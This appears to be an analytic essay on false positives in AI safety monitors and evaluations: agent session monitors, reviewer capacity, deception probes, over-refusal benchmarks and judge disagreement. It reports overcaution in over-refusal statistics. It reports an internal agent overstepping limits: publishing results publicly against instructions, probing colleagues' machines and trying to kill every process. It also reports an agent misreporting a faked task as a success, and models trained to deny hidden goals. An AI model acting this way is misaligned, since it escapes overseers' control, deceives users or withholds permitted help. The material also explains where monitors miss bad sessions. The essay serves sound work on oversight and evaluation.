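AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it took unwanted actions, including publishing results on a public website after being told to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI suspended access to the model until it had built a new monitor.

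The monitor examines the whole session, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. This makes its flags harder to judge, since someone who checks only the latest step may find nothing wrong and mistake a correct flag for a false positive.

When the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may continue if the monitor was "falsely triggered". The user, an employee whose work has stopped, therefore decides whether the alert was a false positive and has an obvious reason to resume. In Anthropic's study, most people in a similar position approved a dangerous command.

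To look for misses, OpenAI reran a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the remaining misses as low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it could on a shared computing system, but the command timed out. The rating is reasonable if severity means actual damage, but the first attempt was a clear violation by the standard of authorisation, even though it failed.

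The rerun used only environments where the model had previously misbehaved, so it could not measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless sessions. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and it has since been reducing "unnecessary interruptions". It does not report how many sessions the monitor paused, how many users resumed, or who decides that an interruption was unnecessary. If OpenAI counts an interruption as unnecessary whenever the user resumes, it could end up tuning the monitor to hasty approvals. Safety staff could check for this by reviewing a random sample of resumed sessions.

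### Reviewers' time sets the threshold

Having safety staff judge every flag would remove the user's conflict of interest, but staff can read only so many sessions a day. With N for the number of sessions, and b, d and f again for the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate, the threshold has to satisfy:

N × (b × d + (1 − b) × f) ≤ number of reviewers × flags each can examine

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and the agent seriously misbehaves in 20 of them. Examining a flagged session takes 12 minutes, so one reviewer can handle 40 in an eight-hour day, and a team of five can handle 200. The company can choose among three thresholds:

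| Threshold | False positive rate | Mistaken flags a day | Bad sessions flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 26 |
| Medium | 0.3% | 300 | 17 of 20 | 8 |
| High | 0.15% | 150 | 14 of 20 | 5 |

With five reviewers, the company can only use the high threshold, and the monitor misses six bad sessions a day. The company may consider those six just as serious as the other 14, but it doesn't have enough staff to look for them.

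The team could keep the low threshold and review a random 200 of the 1,019 flags, but reviewers would see only about four of the bad sessions. It could instead use the medium threshold and review all 317 flags at six minutes each. But if hurried reviewers wrongly dismissed a quarter of the 17 bad sessions, they would catch about 13, fewer than at the high threshold. The official number of false positives would also rise, because each wrongly dismissed flag would count as one.

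A second AI model could sort the flags before reviewers see them, as the second stage of auto mode does. That saves reviewers' time, but someone has to check a sample of the flags it dismissed, as with Microsoft's sorting of its analysts' alerts.

Measuring how many bad sessions the monitor misses takes even more time. At the high threshold, the monitor leaves about 99,800 sessions unflagged each day, six of them bad. On average, reviewers would have to read about 16,600 of these sessions, chosen at random, to find a bad one. That would take the whole team 83 days, during which nobody would examine the flags.

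## Safety evaluators: the test set fixes the answer

Safety evaluators label their test items before running the detector, which avoids the slow search for one bad session among thousands. They assemble one set of items they declare harmful and another they declare harmless, run the detector on both, and count every flag on the harmless set as a false positive. Whoever chose the harmless set therefore decides what counts as a false positive, even if they never look at a flag.

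### Setting the threshold at 1%

When a detector gives each item a score, evaluators often choose the threshold that produces a false positive rate of 1%:

1. Run the detector on the harmless set and record every score.
2. Find the 99th percentile, the score that only 1% of the harmless items exceed, and make it the threshold.
3. Run the detector on the harmful set and report the share that scores above the threshold.

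Suppose a detector scores messages from 0 to 100 and flags those above 60. The evaluators collect 1,000 ordinary messages about recipes, homework and travel, and the detector flags ten of them. It also flags 180 of 200 harmful messages, so the evaluators report 90% detection at 1% false positives.

A second team tests the same detector with 1,000 borderline messages, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses or a novelist's about poisons. These are harmless too, but 150 of them score above 60. To get back to a 1% false positive rate, the team has to raise the threshold to 85, and only 80 of the 200 harmful messages score that high.

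| Harmless set used | Threshold | Ordinary chat flagged | Borderline messages flagged | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 60 | 1% | 15% | 90% |
| Borderline messages | 85 | 0.1% | 1% | 40% |

Both teams can truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate, but the rate users experience depends on what they send. If 5% of their harmless messages are borderline, a threshold of 60 flags 1.7% of all their harmless messages.

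Published results vary just as much. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. With the paper's own defence, a model refused 0.74% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding questions, but 15.56% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model refused 12.22% of that set without the defence, so the defence caused only a minority of these refusals.

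Even two collections of ordinary conversation can give different rates. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of the opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the messages in LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold raised no alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the tasks and source formats changed, it flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of the other's. Zero alerts in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, but not with 36%.

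Test sets sometimes include harmful items as "negatives". *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector for risk that builds up over a conversation. The set first used to choose the detector's threshold included many direct, single-message attacks as negatives. That threshold flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in the sample.

Updating the model can also shift the scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes that companies keep their set of harmless items and run it through each new version of the model to estimate the new false positive rate. This check takes little effort, but it covers only the kinds of harmless item that the company kept.

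A few wrong labels matter a great deal when evaluators allow only 1% false positives. Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages labeled as ordinary chat, and the ten that score highest are harmful. The detector would be right to flag those ten, but the evaluators would record a 1% false positive rate and set the threshold higher than necessary, so the detector would miss other harmful messages. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calls the false positive rates it measured on five public datasets "apparent" because nobody had exhaustively checked those datasets for unsafe content.

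### A lie detector at 1%

Most people would agree that a request for a recipe is harmless. It is much harder to say whether an AI model's answer is deceptive, because deception may depend on what the model believes and intends. Researchers have tried to detect it with probes, which read a model's internal activity as it writes.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the best-known probes in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill's team trained it. The team gave a model simple factual statements, each under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The probe learned to tell from the model's internal activity which instruction the model had received. The team left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe could not just learn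 whether the statement was true.

They then tested the probe on responses in which a model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a test or played a deceptive role. Its AUROC was above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The harmless set for the 1% threshold was Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The researchers reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold.

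*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores from all the responses. With this corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

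The drop means the corrected threshold is higher, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless responses. This can happen if short answers score unusually high. For example, if two of 100 answers are three words long and the rest are much longer, those two make up 2% of the answers but hardly any of the tokens.

The 1% figure also applies only to text like Alpaca's. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. A user who asks for a story about a con artist gets text that is full of lies but deceives nobody. Testing the probe on harmless everyday instructions gives little idea of how often it would flag such a story.

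### Do the test sets contain real deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise a more basic objection. Chughtai had helped to build the 2025 probe. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, at least for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three obstacles:

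- **A false statement may be a reflex.** A dog that whines to be let out, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no plan to mislead her. To find out, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.
- **The model may be playing a part.** In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its answer with stage directions about snapping to attention. The test labels the answer dishonest, but the model may have treated the request as a writing exercise. The insider trading test has the same problem.
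- **The prompt may change what the model believes.** When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it was very hard to talk out of this. They conclude that the instruction had probably changed its belief, which would make its answer honest.

If the labels are wrong, the error rates are wrong too. When a probe doesn't flag the agent's answer, that counts as a miss, although a good detector of strategic deception may be right not to flag it. Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently show that the probes work on the kind of deception that matters most, but they don't claim that the probes fail.

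Cooney and colleagues found more reasons to distrust the labels. They had an AI model check answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave under pressure to lie. The checking model disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model could be wrong too, but the researchers' spot checks of the underlying questions found a comparably high error rate.

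They then trained 13 models to have a hidden trait and deny it, and kept only the responses in which a model's written reasoning clearly showed that it knew the denial was false. On these lies, a probe of the 2025 type had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. It had scored 0.85 when the models had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

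### Four answers to the labelling problem

Researchers have responded by changing what they try to detect. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) targets "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach promising, but warned that it still requires knowing what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoid having to determine this in training by using transcripts in which the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. For example, a model gives a false answer and then says yes when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

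They collected 163,016 transcripts and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, treating Claude Fable 5's verdicts as correct. They then tested probes on coding agents secretly pursuing a second task. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than an AI monitor that read the agent's actions.

This is good evidence that probes can find hidden tasks, and it doesn't depend on how deception is defined. But the researchers set the threshold on the same harmless steps they tested on, so the false positive rate was 1% by construction. In longer sessions, asking the agent whether it had done anything the user didn't request led to false positives, so they asked about a hidden side task instead. They acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments.

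One model from Hollinsworth and colleagues promotes an invented cloud company to business customers and denies having a hidden goal. The probe caught 94% of these denials to business customers, but only 2% of those to free users, whom the model had learned to treat normally. They suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is not a lie and the probe was right to ignore it. An auditor who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal would still count the undetected denial as a miss.

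*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out beliefs about intent and compares what an agent tells the user with the record of what it did. One agent could not forward a return label, so it created a text file with the original file's name, emailed that and reported success. That run scored higher on task completion than one in which an agent admitted the failure. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on labels from this comparison, but they call that experiment preliminary.

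von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie by what the model would say as its usual helpful assistant. If it says that the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther, that is a lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user may be misled whatever the model's reason for saying it. The choice of definition changes which flags are mistakes:

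| What the detector should flag | A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | An agent truthfully lists what worked but omits a failure it knew about |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to cause a false belief for some purpose (Smith and colleagues) | False positive if it is only playing a part | Correct if it omitted the failure for that purpose |
| Statements the model believes are false (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Correct if it still believes the Earth is round | False positive |
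| Reports that mislead the user about the task (Zhang and colleagues) | False positive | Correct |
| Statements that contradict the usual assistant's beliefs (von Klinski and colleagues) | Correct | False positive |

The probes may also have learned to recognise something other than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests, often because it tracked obedience to instructions or how likely an answer was. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points to a cause. If the model is always supposed to tell the truth in the training examples, the true answer is also the expected one, so the examples can't show which of the two the probe has learned to recognise.

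Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Matching probes to the type of deception raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80 in their tests. They picked the best probe for each test after seeing the results, so an organisation that has to choose in advance may gain less.

### Requests that a model ought to answer

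Evaluators use the same method to measure over-refusal, except that the "flag" is the model's own refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) follows a common definition under which a model over-refuses if it declines when a safe and plausible answer is possible. It borrows an example from OpenAI in which a person who claims to run a small shop asks about popular shoplifting methods. A model should answer under this definition, although a shoplifter could send the same message. Someone has to decide which requests have a safe answer, and the method differs from test to test.

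Paul Röttger and colleagues handwrote the prompts for *XSTest* (2023), 250 that they thought a model should answer and 200 that it should refuse in most applications. Many of the safe prompts use violent words innocently, such as a question about how to "blow up a balloon". The team concluded that models overreact to particular words. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts generated by a fully automated process, about 1,000 of them especially hard. It also includes 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

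Newer tests draw on professional work:

- *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 real prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The prompts count as legitimate because the competition was authorised. Models were more likely to refuse when a prompt stated that the user was authorised. Like the tester with a signed contract, these students could not prove their status, and mentioning it made things worse.
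- Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, generated 31,920 borderline health prompts automatically and had people validate them.
- *RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts about biological research and a separate set of 15 that a model should refuse. Its designers chose those 15 by fixed criteria, including a clear aim to increase harm and no medical or defensive purpose.

Even the meaning of "over-refusal" can vary. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) asks models to check cancer treatment recommendations and defines "clinical over-refusal" as failing to label a recommendation "Partially Supported" when that label is correct. This includes approving the recommendation without the necessary caveats, so a model that is too permissive can be scored as over-refusing.

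### What current models refuse

Current models have little room left to improve on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found this by running prompts from several of them on six models. Specialised questions give very different results. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused questions in five of eight medical test sets, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In two of the sets, many of the refused questions were about basic science, such as anatomy and how drugs act on receptors. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers mental health, Fable 5 refused only three of 610 conversations, all about neurodegenerative disease.

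A medical examiner would call nearly all the refusals of exam questions mistakes. But the biomedical study appeared in July, when Anthropic was deliberately blocking most biology, so by the company's standard many of those refusals were correct. Tests also differ on whether a block by a company's separate classifier counts as a refusal. *RefusalBench* counts content-filter blocks, while *Door-in-the-Face* records them separately, so a model like Fable 5 could look much more cautious in *RefusalBench*.

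One might expect models that refuse more harmless requests also to refuse more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with freely downloadable weights and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.03). Four of the models show how varied the results on OR-Bench were:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
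|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These are small, older models. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models, including newer ones, on instructions for a health-care robot and found a similar result. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. The correlation between the share of harmless instructions a model refused and the share of harmful ones it obeyed was −0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance.

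Each detector still faces the trade-off. In the invented example, raising the threshold lowers both false positives and detection. But the comparison across models shows that some separate harmful from harmless requests much better than others, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is safe, and a company can't justify its false positives just by pointing out that it has many.

### When the judges disagree

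Human raters often disagree about what is unsafe. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated prompts that a strong safety model had misjudged. Their agreement on whether prompts were harmful had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters called half the prompts harmful, they agreed on about 78% of them. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

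Raters can disagree with a test's labels even when they have a written rule to apply. *BabelSafe* (2026) gave raters the relevant safety rule and asked whether each item broke it. Individual raters matched the test's labels 81.6% of the time, but only 72.6% of the time for responses written to be borderline. With agreement this low, a difference of a few percentage points between two detectors may be due more to the labels than to the detectors.

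Many evaluators now use AI models as judges because they cost less than human raters and are more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three leading models the same detailed rules, and the models agreed unanimously more often than three human raters did in all three categories tested. Where the human and AI majorities disagreed about a user's intent, the paper identifies two recurring kinds of mistake by the humans. It judges these to be mistakes by the standard of the written rules. If the standard were what ordinary people consider harmful, the AI judges might be the ones mistaken in some of these cases.

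AI judges sometimes disagree with one another too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of judges gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in a widely used safety dataset. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges and found that they largely agreed about which responses were refusals but agreed much less about which were harmful. Over-refusal rates may therefore be more reliable than miss rates, provided everyone accepts that the prompts are harmless.

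Some AI judges are also stricter than people. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people each reviewed 76 responses that an AI judge had labelled unsafe and 76 it had labelled safe. They disagreed with 12% of the "unsafe" verdicts but only 2% of the "safe" ones. One person rejected 20% of the "unsafe" verdicts and another 7%, so the judge's false discovery rate depends on who checks it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports that AI judges systematically confuse discussing a danger with recommending it, which is one source of excessive strictness.

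A judge may also decline to answer, and the false positive rate then depends on how the evaluator counts the unjudged records. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked AI models to screen 100 harmful and 100 harmless biological records. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a verdict on only 63 of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-v4-flash gave a verdict on 66 and wrongly flagged 12, a false positive rate of 18%. The rate would be 12% if the evaluator counted the 34 unjudged records as correctly passed.

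### Should the test set stay fixed?

A fixed test set makes results comparable, because every detector faces the same items under the same labels and none can benefit from easier traffic. User complaints also can't change the labels. Coverity's customers could make a correct warning count as a false positive by misunderstanding it, but a user who dislikes a refusal can't relabel the test prompt. Alert fatigue doesn't directly affect the score either, because nobody in the test has to deal with the flags.

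Researchers often change the test sets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 of XSTest's safe prompts and 962 manually filtered prompts from OR-Bench. Removing bad prompts can improve a test, but two papers' "XSTest" scores may then measure different things. A company can also choose which harmless set's results to advertise, and results on ordinary chat will usually look better.

A test set that stays fixed preserves its authors' view of what is harmful. For example, a test built from Anthropic's July 2026 rules would record a miss when a tool let through some of the vulnerability searches that the company has deliberately allowed since September. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for labelling prompts safe or unsafe without enough justification. Its security experts added a dual-use category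 and looked for pairs of prompts that had the same label but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. This makes the reasons for a label easier to challenge, but someone still has to decide which dual-use requests to allow.

Fixed test sets may also differ greatly from real use. The hardest OR-Bench prompts were chosen because they tend to provoke refusals, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how often it will refuse an ordinary user. The prompts from the cyber defence competition are more realistic, but defenders wrote all of them. On a public service, attackers would send some of the same prompts, but a model that answered them all would still get a perfect score on the test.
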